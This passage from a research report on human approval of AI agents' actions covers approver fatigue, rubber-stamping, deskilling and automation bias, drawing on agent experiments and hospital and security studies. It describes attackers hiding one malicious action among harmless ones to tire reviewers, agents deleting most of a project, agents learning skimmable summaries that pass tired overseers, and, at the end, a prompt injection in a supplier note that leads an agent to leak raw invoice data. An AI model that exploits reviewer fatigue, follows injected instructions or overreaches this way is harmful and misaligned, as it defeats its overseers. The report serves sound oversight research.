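Approvers who aren't tired may still have good reason to skip reading requests. In the worked example, the approver spends three hours reading 120 requests to find one dangerous one. If the approver's time costs the company €60 an hour, each dangerous request costs €180 to find, even if the approver never misses any. That is clearly worth spending to stop a fraudulent payment of €4,800 but not to protect a disposable test folder, so a developer who clicks through prompts about such a folder may be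 behaving sensibly.

The approver spends the three hours, but the company bears most of the loss if something goes wrong. An approver with other work to do may therefore stop reading well before it is in the company's interest to stop.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

The most direct evidence about attention to agents' requests comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

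The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. Their refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

With this many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6 per cent is only about two points either way. It is much less certain how far the figure applies outside the experiment. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted everything, so some may have seen the danger and approved the command anyway. The experiment may therefore understate how often people refuse such commands in their real work. It could also overstate refusals, because people who know they are being evaluated tend to be more careful, and a real attacker would try to make a command look harmless.

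Fatigue within the session explains only part of the failure, because testers approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands even early on. Some may have approved them out of habit from earlier work with similar prompts, or because they expected nothing dangerous to appear. Others may not have recognised the command as dangerous, which is a failure of understanding, the third premise. How likely that is depends on who the testers were. They are "paid professional testers" in the article's text but developers in the caption of its chart, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

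The fall from 17 to 5 per cent might also partly reflect who was in each group. Someone who clicks quickly gets through more prompts, so careless testers may be overrepresented among those who saw more than 50. Anthropic does not report a correction for this. The direction of the fall does fit the habituation experiments, in which fewer people noticed a change in a dialog box after more exposure to it.

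Anthropic had a commercial interest in the outcome, because it used the experiment to justify making auto mode the default. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI agents, is nonetheless convinced that constant prompts do not make people behave safely. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. That advice makes sense only if people can do much better than 13.6 per cent when they know a particular request matters.

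A smaller experiment supports that possibility. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through 18 everyday actions in a simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved each action individually let 40.3 per cent of these through and caught about 60 per cent. Any of four differences could explain the better result: bad requests were common, the session was short, participants had practised on examples beforehand, and the requests were in plain language.

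Yan also found that fewer prompts do not guarantee more careful answers. Another group, which set rules in advance, saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18 but let more of the unwanted actions through, mostly by approving them when asked. With so few prompts, fatigue is probably not what limits how carefully people review them.

### The worked example at 13.6 per cent

The testers' 13.6 per cent should replace the whole of the earlier 59 per cent estimate, not just the probability of paying attention, because a tester could fail by not reading, by not understanding or by not caring. (It leaves out late answers, which would lower the rate further at a gate that fails open.)

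The approver would then stop one or two of the week's ten dangerous requests instead of about six, and would stop none in almost a quarter of weeks.

The decline within a session could make this worse. At 30 requests an hour, the approver passes the 50th request after an hour and 40 minutes. If the catch rate were 17 per cent for the first 50 requests of the day and 5 per cent for the other 190, the daily average would be 7.5 per cent, and the approver would stop less than one dangerous request per week. Breaks might restore some attention, so this figure is pessimistic. But the company pays for six hours of review a day on the assumption that 90 seconds is enough for the approver to read each request properly, and the experiment gives little reason to believe that.

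### Prompts in everyday use

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code customers approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. The company takes this as a sign that many users approve reflexively, but the figure is weak evidence on its own, because even a perfect approver in the worked example would approve more than 99 per cent of requests.

Claude Code users approve nearly every command but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval. The two rates do not measure the same thing, because many of the rejections probably mean that the user wanted a different approach, not that the plan was dangerous. They do show that people who approve nearly every command are willing to object when something concerns their own goals.

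Many users have also turned off some or all permission prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking. Five per cent allowed any shell command, and another 43 per cent allowed programs such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell command can. Sixty-two per cent had either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that skips permission checks, and 25 per cent of interactive sessions started in that mode. Removing a prompt is closer to a reasoned choice than to habituation.

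*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Sixty-four per cent said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. By type, the share ranged from 21 per cent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 per cent for using the internet or connected tools.

Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote were only slightly less likely than others to often approve some type of action without close review (61 per cent compared with 67 per cent), a difference that could be due to chance. When developers were asked why they interrupt agents, 65 per cent cited a misunderstood task and only 34 per cent cited a risky or destructive command. Like the rejected plans, these answers suggest that developers concentrate on whether the agent is doing the right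 job.

Of the developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who did not. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both their awareness of incidents and their approval habits. This makes it doubtful that telling approvers about past accidents would be enough to make them review carefully, though it does not show that awareness makes people careless.

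Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then ran a survey in which 107 people answered questions about permission requests. About 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skimmed them and 21 per cent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Some interviewees said they lacked the attention to keep up: "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests." Others saw less need to read requests because they relied on a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach.

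However, 77 per cent of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64 per cent said they did so when a request was unexpected. If so, an approver's average scrutiny understates their scrutiny of requests that look risky. Both surveys rely on self-reports, and neither used a representative sample. The share who claim to read carefully is far higher than the share of testers who refused the dangerous command, so some respondents may have overstated their care, although the groups differ.

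Skipped reviews also appear in records of real damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, of which 158 described confirmed harm. It attributed 105 of the 290 partly to failures in user review. In 80 of these, the actions were approved automatically, often because the user had turned on "YOLO mode", which lets the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of the same cases, the prompt contained too little information for the user to judge the action. One user turned off a protection against deletion so that an agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project.

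Zhong and colleagues link YOLO mode to decision fatigue, but they also say that users accept the risk to avoid hundreds of prompts per session, which suggests a trade-off as much as exhaustion. The reports cannot show how much protection the prompts would have given, because people who refuse a harmful command rarely report it publicly.

### A model in which more escalation is less safe

If attention falls with the number of requests, sending more actions to the approver could let more dangerous ones through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, works this out with a simple formula. Let ℓ be the number of requests a reviewer has handled so far and r(ℓ) the probability of catching a dangerous one at that point:

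r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − s × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews before fatigue sets in. The reviewer catches every dangerous request up to C. After that, the probability of catching one drops by s with each request until it reaches a floor, r_min. Turan sets s at 0.02 and r_min at 0.2. With a capacity of 25, that probability is 0.6 at the 45th request and 0.2 from the 65th onwards.

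Turan applied the formula to 125 possible actions by coding agents, chosen to include many hard cases. Software gave each action a risk score and escalated those above a threshold to a reviewer. A dangerous action could get through if it scored too low to be escalated or if the tired reviewer approved it. Lowering the threshold reduces the number of dangerous actions that skip review but increases the number that the reviewer approves.

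| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions escalated at the safest setting | Danger that gets through at that setting | Danger that gets through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, letting about a third of the actions run without review reduces the share of danger that gets through from 57 to 42 per cent.

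The same formula roughly illustrates the trade-off in the worked example. With a capacity of 25, no recovery during the day and dangerous requests equally likely at any point, an approver who sees all 240 requests would catch about 35 per cent of the dangerous ones. If a filter automatically approved half the requests, all of them safe, the approver would see 120 and catch about 50 per cent of the dangerous ones. The filter could mistakenly approve 30 per cent of the dangerous requests before the company was worse off than without it.

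An attacker can exploit reviewer fatigue by surrounding one malicious action with harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, if the gate escalates 88 per cent of routine actions, the attack succeeds 40 per cent of the time after 50 harmless actions. If it escalates 26 per cent, the reviewer does not tire until the attacker has sent about 100 harmless actions.

All of these results depend on a decline that Turan assumed and did not measure in people. Turan acknowledges this and proposes a study to fit the curve to real reviewers. The labels that mark actions as dangerous are also one person's judgement. The assumption that a fresh reviewer is perfect seems especially doubtful, because the testers refused only about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in their sessions. If real approvers start that low, cutting the number of requests will recover less than the model predicts. It could still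 help in a way the model leaves out, because removing safe requests makes dangerous ones more common among those that remain.

### Loss of skill

Rest may restore an overseer's attention within hours or days. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI also gradually erodes the skills an overseer needs.

The argument goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about operators of automated industrial plants. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the system and take over when it fails. Both tasks require knowledge of the process. People retrieve knowledge easily only if they use it often, and they develop it only by acting and seeing the results. Automation takes away that practice. Yet when the operator has to step in, the problem is usually an uncommon one, so the job demands more skill than before.

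Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of the time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. A finance manager who paid invoices by hand for ten years knows how suppliers normally announce a new bank account, but a successor who has only approved agents' payments may not. An approver learns little from clicking through 240 requests a day, because they seldom find out which approvals were mistakes.

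Bainbridge also argued that if a company uses a computer because it makes better decisions than its operator would, the operator cannot check whether each decision is correct, only whether it seems acceptable. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

Refusing a payment takes no manual skill and is usually safe, whereas a plant operator who takes over a chemical process can make things worse. The main skill an approver risks losing is judgement.

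Mitchell and colleagues raise the possibility of a feedback loop that did not exist in Bainbridge's plants. A tired overseer approves whatever sounds fluent. If developers then treat approvals as a sign of success and train the system on them, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes the next overseer's job harder. Mitchell and colleagues have only indirect evidence for skill loss. It includes developers' own accounts and early findings of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, but no test of approvers before and after months on the job.

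They also answer three objections. One is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. There is some evidence of adaptation. In records of Claude Code sessions cited by Wu and colleagues, experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. These users may have become more selective rather than less capable, though we cannot tell from the records whether they interrupted at the right moments.

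Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations and logs help but do not solve the problem, because they still depend on a reader with the skill and energy to use them. They also reject the idea that well-aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what people intend, will make oversight unnecessary. They argue that nobody has demonstrated such systems and that laws and safety frameworks require human oversight now. This second argument shows that oversight is still needed, but not that a person can do it well.

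The most direct remedy is for overseers to regularly do the underlying work without AI, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. Bainbridge similarly suggested a short period of manual control in each shift. In the worked example, the approver could process invoices by hand for half an hour a day, but the resulting backlog would take another hour and a half to clear.

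## Rubber-stamping: evidence from hospital alerts and security warnings

Rubber-stamping means approving a request without an assessment that could have led to refusal. An approver who accepts a genuine invoice, but would also have accepted it with a fraudster's account number, has rubber-stamped it even though the payment does no harm. Someone who studies a dangerous command, misreads it and lets it run has not rubber-stamped it. The damage may be as bad, but this approver needs a clearer request or better training, because being told to pay attention will not help.

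Nobody can recognise a rubber stamp from a single approval, because the definition depends on what the approver would have done with a different request. It takes a pattern of decisions, and the most obvious one, the approval rate, is a poor guide.

### What an approval rate can show

Let d be the share of requests that are dangerous, c the catch rate and f the share of safe requests that the approver refuses. Then

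approval rate = 1 − dc − (1 − d)f

If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, four very different approvers compare as follows:

| Approver | Safe requests refused | Catch rate | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Catches every danger but is overcautious | 3% | 100% | 96.9% |
| Refuses 3 per cent of requests at random | 3% | 3% | 97% |

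The approval rates of the perfect approver and the one who approves everything differ by a tenth of a percentage point. Even that difference may not appear, because a batch of 1,000 requests has a 37 per cent chance of containing no dangerous ones, in which case both approve every request. The last two approvers look almost identical, although one stops every dangerous request and the other stops hardly any.

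When dangerous requests are rare, the approval rate mostly reflects how often the approver refuses safe ones. This is useful to know if colleagues complain about delays, but the rate is a very poor measure of protection. An approver given a target for refusals could meet it by refusing requests at random.

### How a drug alert works

Hospitals have far more data on this kind of decision than companies that use AI agents do. Many have software that checks prescriptions and warns the doctor about a dangerous dose, a recorded allergy or a harmful combination of drugs. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues, 2022) describes the process at University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium. When a doctor orders a drug, the software looks for interacting drugs ordered for the same patient within seven days before or after. If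 it finds a combination that the hospital's experts class as very severe, it interrupts the order. To override the alert, the doctor types a reason and confirms it with a password. A pharmacist reviews overrides later and contacts the doctor if one looks unsafe.

Overriding a hospital alert is like approving an agent's request in that a busy person is interrupted, usually over something harmless, and can let the action proceed with a few seconds' work. But the doctor is defending their own decision. They chose the drug, know the patient and may have already considered the interaction, while an approver is judging a proposal from software that a colleague set to work. The doctor also sees a warning, whereas the approver usually sees reasons to go ahead. Excessive trust in computers would therefore have opposite effects, leading a doctor to obey a bad alert and an approver to accept a bad request.

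A pharmacist or nurse may still catch the doctor's mistake, but no one else checks a lone approver's decisions. The approver's job is harder than the doctor's in most of these respects.

### How often clinicians override, and how often they are right

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. Clinicians overrode between 46.2 and 96.2 per cent of alerts, depending on the study, meaning that they dismissed the alert and proceeded as planned. In some of the studies, pharmacists or physicians also checked patients' records to judge whether each override was appropriate. The share they judged appropriate ranged from 29.4 to 100 per cent. These ranges are too wide for an average to mean much, so the individual studies are more informative.

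*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) examined alerts about drugs that need caution in patients with weak kidneys. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) examined drug interaction alerts in primary care practices that had already screened out many unimportant warnings. It sampled overrides from the 62 clinicians who overrode most often. A 2020 study by Edrees and colleagues, which Chou, Boyce and colleagues (2021) summarise in *Designing and evaluating contextualized drug–drug interaction algorithms*, covered high-priority interaction alerts at a large academic health system. The trade news site EHRIntelligence reports on a study in which clinicians overrode all 42,195 alerts.

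| Alerts | Share that clinicians overrode | Share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney-related, outpatients (Cho and colleagues) | 78.2% | 29.4% |
| High-priority interactions (Edrees and colleagues) | 87.3% | 45.4% |
| Interactions, primary care (Slight and colleagues) | about 60% | 68.2% |
| "Avoid medication" (EHRIntelligence) | 100% | 76.5% |
| "Dose change" (EHRIntelligence) | 100% | 90.5% |

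The clinicians who overrode alerts most often did not make the worst decisions. Reviewers approved of fewer than a third of the overrides in the first row, although clinicians overrode these alerts less often than the alerts in three of the other four rows.

At Leuven, the software produced 38,409 very severe alerts in two years, and doctors overrode 88.2 per cent of them. Pharmacists reviewed 14,320 of the overrides and saw no reason to act on 96.8 per cent.

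Inappropriate overrides seem to lead to more harm to patients than appropriate ones. Five of the studies in the review by Poly and colleagues compared harm after the two kinds of override. In one, from intensive care, harmful drug events followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. Edrees and colleagues found a smaller gap, with 9.4 per cent for inappropriate overrides and 4.3 per cent for appropriate ones. The intensive care figures include events that the drug may not have caused. Neither study assigned patients at random, so part of the difference could be because the patients whose alerts were inappropriately overridden were sicker.

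Harm may also be rare in absolute terms. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) found only one study of what happened to patients after clinicians overrode allergy alerts, and harm was infrequent in that study.

### The objection that the alerts are poor

Many overrides are correct because the alerts are bad. Nearly half of Leuven's very severe alerts concerned two blood thinners, and doctors overrode 92.2 per cent of these. Usually the doctor was replacing one drug with the other, but the software used a 14-day window and could not distinguish a switch from prescribing both drugs together.

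Allergy alerts can be worse. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) found that clinicians at a hospital in Alabama overrode 98.9 per cent of 101,492 allergy alerts from a single year. Only 9.7 per cent of the alerts involved the exact drug on the patient's allergy list; related drugs triggered the rest. In 70 per cent of cases the patient had received the drug before, often after someone had recorded the allergy.

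Doctors override fewer alerts when the alerts are more relevant. Chou and colleagues cite a hospital project that tailored nearly a third of its interaction alerts to the patient's situation and suppressed another sixth. The override rate fell from 93.9 to 46.8 per cent without requiring doctors to be more diligent.

A recent review, *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (Xie, Liu and He, 2026), warns against equating overrides with fatigue, inattention or unsafe care. A rapid review by AHRQ, a US government health agency, *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, concludes that alert systems reduce medication errors despite high override rates. Their effect on patients' health is less certain. For drug interaction alerts, a review of literature up to the end of 2024, *Effect of electronic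 drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, describes a benefit to patients' health as unproven.

The objection means that high override rates alone don't prove doctors were careless, but it doesn't show that they were reviewing the alerts. In the study that EHRIntelligence reports, only 12.5 per cent of the "dose change" alerts were appropriate. A clinician who dismissed all of them unread would have been right nearly nine times in ten, which is about what the reviewers found.

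### What survives the objection

To distinguish review from luck, we have to look at the valid alerts separately. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) make this possible in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, for which a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse examined the records behind 382 alerts in the emergency department of a large hospital in Seoul.

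| | Doctor heeded the alert | Doctor overrode it | Unclear whether the response was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 relevant alerts | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| 354 irrelevant alerts | 8 | 340 | 6 |

The doctors responded appropriately to 92.4 per cent of the alerts, but they would have done about as well by overriding every alert, since 92.7 per cent were irrelevant. They caught 46 per cent of the 28 alerts that mattered.

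However, the clinicians heeded nearly half of the relevant alerts and about 2 per cent of the irrelevant ones, a difference far too large to be chance. Something about the patient or the alert was influencing them, so they were not simply rubber-stamping.

The 46 per cent figure is shaky. It comes from only 28 cases, so the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from about 30 to 64 per cent. The sample covered types of alert that doctors often override. The alerts appeared as on-screen text that didn't interrupt anyone, so some doctors may never have seen them. The three reviewers agreed only moderately on which alerts were relevant, and less on which responses were right.

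The Seoul study also shows that a computer log can overstate how often doctors heed alerts. The log recorded 182 of the 382 alerts as heeded, but Park and colleagues found that about 155 of those 182 were really overrides, because the doctor had ordered the same drug again within 48 hours. A company that counts its approver's refusals could make the same mistake if agents resubmit refused actions.

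The Alabama data look much more like rubber-stamping. Clinicians overrode 98.5 per cent of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9 per cent of the others. Whether the patient had already received the drug should be one of the most useful facts in judging an alert, yet the override rate was 98.9 per cent for patients who had and 98.8 per cent for those who had not. If clinicians were weighing severity and previous use, the gaps would probably be bigger. Doctors at the hospital told Masud and colleagues informally that they often expect such alerts and pick a meaningless reason for overriding them, such as the default option. However, nearly all the alerts may have been false, including those about life-threatening reactions, in which case even careful clinicians would have overridden almost all of them.

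In Leuven, pharmacists reviewed 8,159 overrides of the blood-thinner alert and found 88 (1.1 per cent) in which the patient really did have orders for both drugs. Each time, the doctor had typed a reason for ignoring the alert. The pharmacists advised a change, and the doctors accepted the advice in all 88 cases. If the doctors had weighed the risk and chosen to take it, at least one would presumably have argued. Some had probably meant to cancel the older drug and forgotten, and others may have dismissed a familiar alert without checking.

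Dangerous cases were about as rare among those overrides as among the requests in the worked example (0.8 per cent), and a second person with relevant training could find at least some of them. The number the pharmacists missed is unknown, because they let nearly 99 per cent of these overrides stand and nobody planted errors to test them.

### Repeated alerts

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards et al., 2017) tested two explanations for why clinicians stop responding to alerts. One is overload, where people receive more information than they can sort. The other is desensitisation, where people respond less to an alert as it becomes familiar. The data came from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York and included about 1.3 million reminders, for example that a patient was due for a vaccine, and 326,000 drug alerts.

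For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians became 30 per cent less likely to accept any given reminder. Acceptance also fell by 10 per cent when the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year rose by five percentage points. The number of patients a clinician saw made no detectable difference. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not fall over the following months, although desensitisation would predict a decline.

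These results are hard to reconcile with the laboratory evidence on habituation. Monthly averages for six reminders might be too coarse to show the effect, and people may respond differently to a vaccine reminder than to a warning of danger. The drug alerts could not show whether clinicians habituated, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1 per cent of them, leaving almost no room for a decline. The study was also observational, so clinicians who received many repeated alerts may have differed from others in other ways.

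Still, it makes sense for a company to remove repeated requests first. An approver who is asked ten times a day to let an agent read the same folder learns to expect nothing new from requests. If the folder holds nothing sensitive, replacing those requests with one standing permission would sacrifice little protection.

### Browser warnings and the effect of design

Web browsers warn users about sites that may contain malicious software, sites that impersonate others to steal passwords, and connections whose security certificate the browser cannot verify. Like an agent's approver, the user can stop or go ahead. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) used anonymous data from Chrome and Firefox to study how people responded to more than 25 million of these warnings in ordinary browsing.

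Users continued past at most about a quarter of the warnings about malicious and fraudulent sites, which contradicted a common belief that people ignore all security warnings. Chrome users continued past 70.2 per cent of certificate warnings, compared with 33.0 per cent for Firefox users.

People may have heeded the first kind of warning more than certificate warnings because it was more accurate. Certificate warnings often result from a website owner's carelessness, so users who continue usually come to no harm and learn to continue next time. The gap between the browsers may have other causes. Firefox required more clicks to proceed, and it could remember an exception so that the same site did not trigger the warning again. The two browsers also had different users.

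In a 2014 follow-up experiment, Felt and colleagues showed some Chrome users a copy of the Firefox warning to isolate the effect of its appearance and extra steps. The share who continued past the warning fell from 67.9 to 56.1 per cent. Design accounted for roughly a third of the gap between the two browsers, a large effect for a change to one screen.

Neither study could establish whether a given user was right to continue. A design that makes proceeding tedious will discourage people from visiting safe sites as well as dangerous ones, much as the hard-stop drug alert in Philadelphia delayed treatment that some patients needed. If approvals fall after an approval gate is redesigned, that is an improvement only if the catch rate has risen.

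### 1.2 seconds per claim

The closest match to a person approving an agent's proposals may come from health insurance. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, a 2023 investigation by the US news organisation ProPublica, describes software that compared each claim's test or procedure with a list of diagnoses the insurer would pay for. If they did not match, the software marked the claim for denial and passed it to one of Cigna's doctors to sign. Many US states require a doctor's review before an insurer rejects a claim on medical grounds.

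According to internal records that ProPublica obtained, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said signing 50 denials took ten seconds and that the doctors did not open patients' files.

In this case the software proposed denials and doctors approved them, so a high denial rate was the sign of a rubber stamp. Cigna replied that the process sped up payment for common, low-cost tests, and that it took place after treatment and so denied nobody care. That is a better defense of the software's rules than of the doctors' signatures. If the rules were accurate, most denials would have been correct without a doctor. A doctor who never opened the file could not have noticed if the rules were inaccurate. ProPublica's figures do not show how many of the denials were wrong.

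### Planted test items

The most direct way to detect rubber-stamping is to add requests that deserve refusal and count how many the approver refuses. Airports do this with threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they spot the threat. The system then shows them that it was fictional and records a hit or a miss.

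Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers used the same method. A company can use it if approving a planted request has no effect, for example because the software discards the action. Pairs of requests work especially well, such as a genuine invoice followed some weeks later by a near copy with one altered account number. If the decision never changes when the important detail does, the approver is not assessing that detail.

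A few planted items are enough to identify the worst approvers, because an approver with a catch rate of 60 per cent would miss five in a row only about once in 100 tries. Smaller differences take longer to detect. With 50 planted items, an observed catch rate of 60 per cent has a margin of error of about 14 points, so a company could not reliably tell a slightly better month from a slightly worse one.

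Planted items may not resemble real attacks, which weakens the test. A pasted X-ray image can look slightly artificial, and a screener who learns to spot pasted images will score well without getting better at finding weapons. Approvers could likewise learn that test invoices always come from unfamiliar suppliers. Planted items also sharpen attention, so the results show how well approvers perform when they know about the tests, which is fine as long as the tests continue.

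Screening images also cover only one step of airport security. In 2015 ABC News reported that US government investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. A company could run an equivalent test by sending a false invoice through the whole process, starting with the agent that reads it. This costs more, and the company has to make sure that no money leaves even if no one catches the invoice.

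### Decision times

Most approval software can record when a request appeared on screen and when the approver answered, which makes response times easy to check. An adult reads roughly four words a second, so somebody who approves a 60-word request in two seconds has not read it all.

An approver can answer quickly without being careless. They may recognise a monthly payment from its first line, or may have discussed the request with a colleague beforehand. Batching also distorts response times, because someone who reads 20 requests in a list and then approves them together will appear to have spent no time on 19 of them. Slow answers are even weaker evidence of careful review, since the approver may have been doing something else.

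Comparing approval times across requests partly avoids this problem. An approver who spends four seconds each on a routine renewal and a command to delete a live database is probably not telling them apart. But the measure becomes less useful once the company makes it a target, because an approver who must keep each request open for 30 seconds can leave it open without reading it.

### Asking for reasons

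An auditor can also pick past approvals at random and ask the approver what each action would have done and what would have made them refuse it. Unlike a planted item, this can show whether the approver understood the request as well as whether they looked at it.

Hospitals have tried a simpler version, asking clinicians to give a reason when they override an alert. Poly and colleagues found that clinicians most often wrote that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before, but nothing confirmed that any monitoring followed. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023), a study of a Saudi hospital, clinicians selected no reason for 13 per cent of overrides. Requiring a reason would have produced more answers, but the default answers in Alabama suggest that many of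 them would have been of little use.

A stock phrase is less likely to satisfy an interviewer, but people can sincerely explain decisions they never made. In a 2005 experiment, Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked participants to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had picked it. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps, and many justified their choice by citing features of the face they had rejected. Similarly, an approver shown an old request could come up with a good reason for approving it only when asked. The auditor can guard against this by mixing in a few requests that the approver refused or never saw, without saying which they are. But this check is unfair to honest approvers, because even someone who carefully reads 240 requests a day will have forgotten most of them by the end of the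 week.

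## Informed approval: what the approver can tell from a request

The third premise, understanding, is that the request includes what the approver needs to know and the approver can make sense of it. Without both, the approval protects nobody, even if the approver is well rested, has few requests waiting and reads each one to the end.

### The command, its effect and its authorisation

Suppose an agent asks to run a command that deletes a folder called "export_old" from a company server. An approver from the finance department might read the whole command without realising that it deletes anything. An engineer would recognise the deletion but might not know that the folder holds the only copy of last year's customer complaints. Even someone who knew both might not know whether the colleague who gave the agent its task wanted the folder deleted. Most approval prompts show only the command,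 without explaining its effect or whether it fits what somebody authorised.

Yan's experiment with everyday actions shows that people can approve an action the user did not ask for even when they understand what it will do. Every prompt gave the data, recipient or amount in plain language, yet participants who approved each action individually allowed about 40 per cent of the unrequested actions. They allowed 88 per cent of the calls to an airport to confirm a flight, but only 21 per cent of the public posts announcing that the user was travelling. They seem to have judged whether an action looked helpful or intrusive rather than whether the task called for it.

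Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Participants played the role of the user, and a user can decide on the spot that phoning the airport is a good idea. An approver acting for a colleague usually can't, because the colleague decided what the agent was supposed to do.

### Automation bias

An agent's request to pay an invoice is also a recommendation to pay it. Automation bias, or relying too much on a machine's output, can lead the approver to accept that recommendation and discount evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. An approver would make this error by approving a payment that the agent labeled "verified" even though the screen shows an unfamiliar account number.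 In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm.

Fatigue can lead to the same mistake, but it builds up over many requests and eases with rest. Automation bias can affect even the first request of the day, and it makes people err towards whatever the system suggested. Researchers can therefore measure it by comparing how people perform with correct and incorrect advice.

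*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes such an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. An approver in the worked example sees 119 safe requests for every dangerous one, and so has far more opportunity to come to trust the agent than the radiologists had in ten mammograms.

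Other studies have found much weaker effects. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) points out that many of the studies that found automation bias used paid online workers with no stake in the task, or experts doing unfamiliar work. When experts did tasks that matched their jobs, the evidence for automation bias was much weaker or absent. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, found a rate of about 7 per cent. Time pressure did not change that rate, though there may have been too few cases to detect a change. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US military academy at West Point were less likely than the general public to follow wrong AI advice. An approver who knows the work and cares about the outcome may therefore do better than Dratsch's radiologists.

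The effort of disagreeing also affects what people approve. Approving a payment takes one click, while refusing it may mean phoning the supplier and explaining the delay to a colleague. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer more to an algorithm as its output becomes harder to check.

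### A permitted step that completes a forbidden sequence

Checking is especially hard when the evidence isn't in the request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that could come from the invoice-handling company. A user asks an agent to check the suppliers' invoices against the accounts and to give an outside auditor "summary totals only". One supplier's note contains hidden instructions, which the agent follows by copying the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

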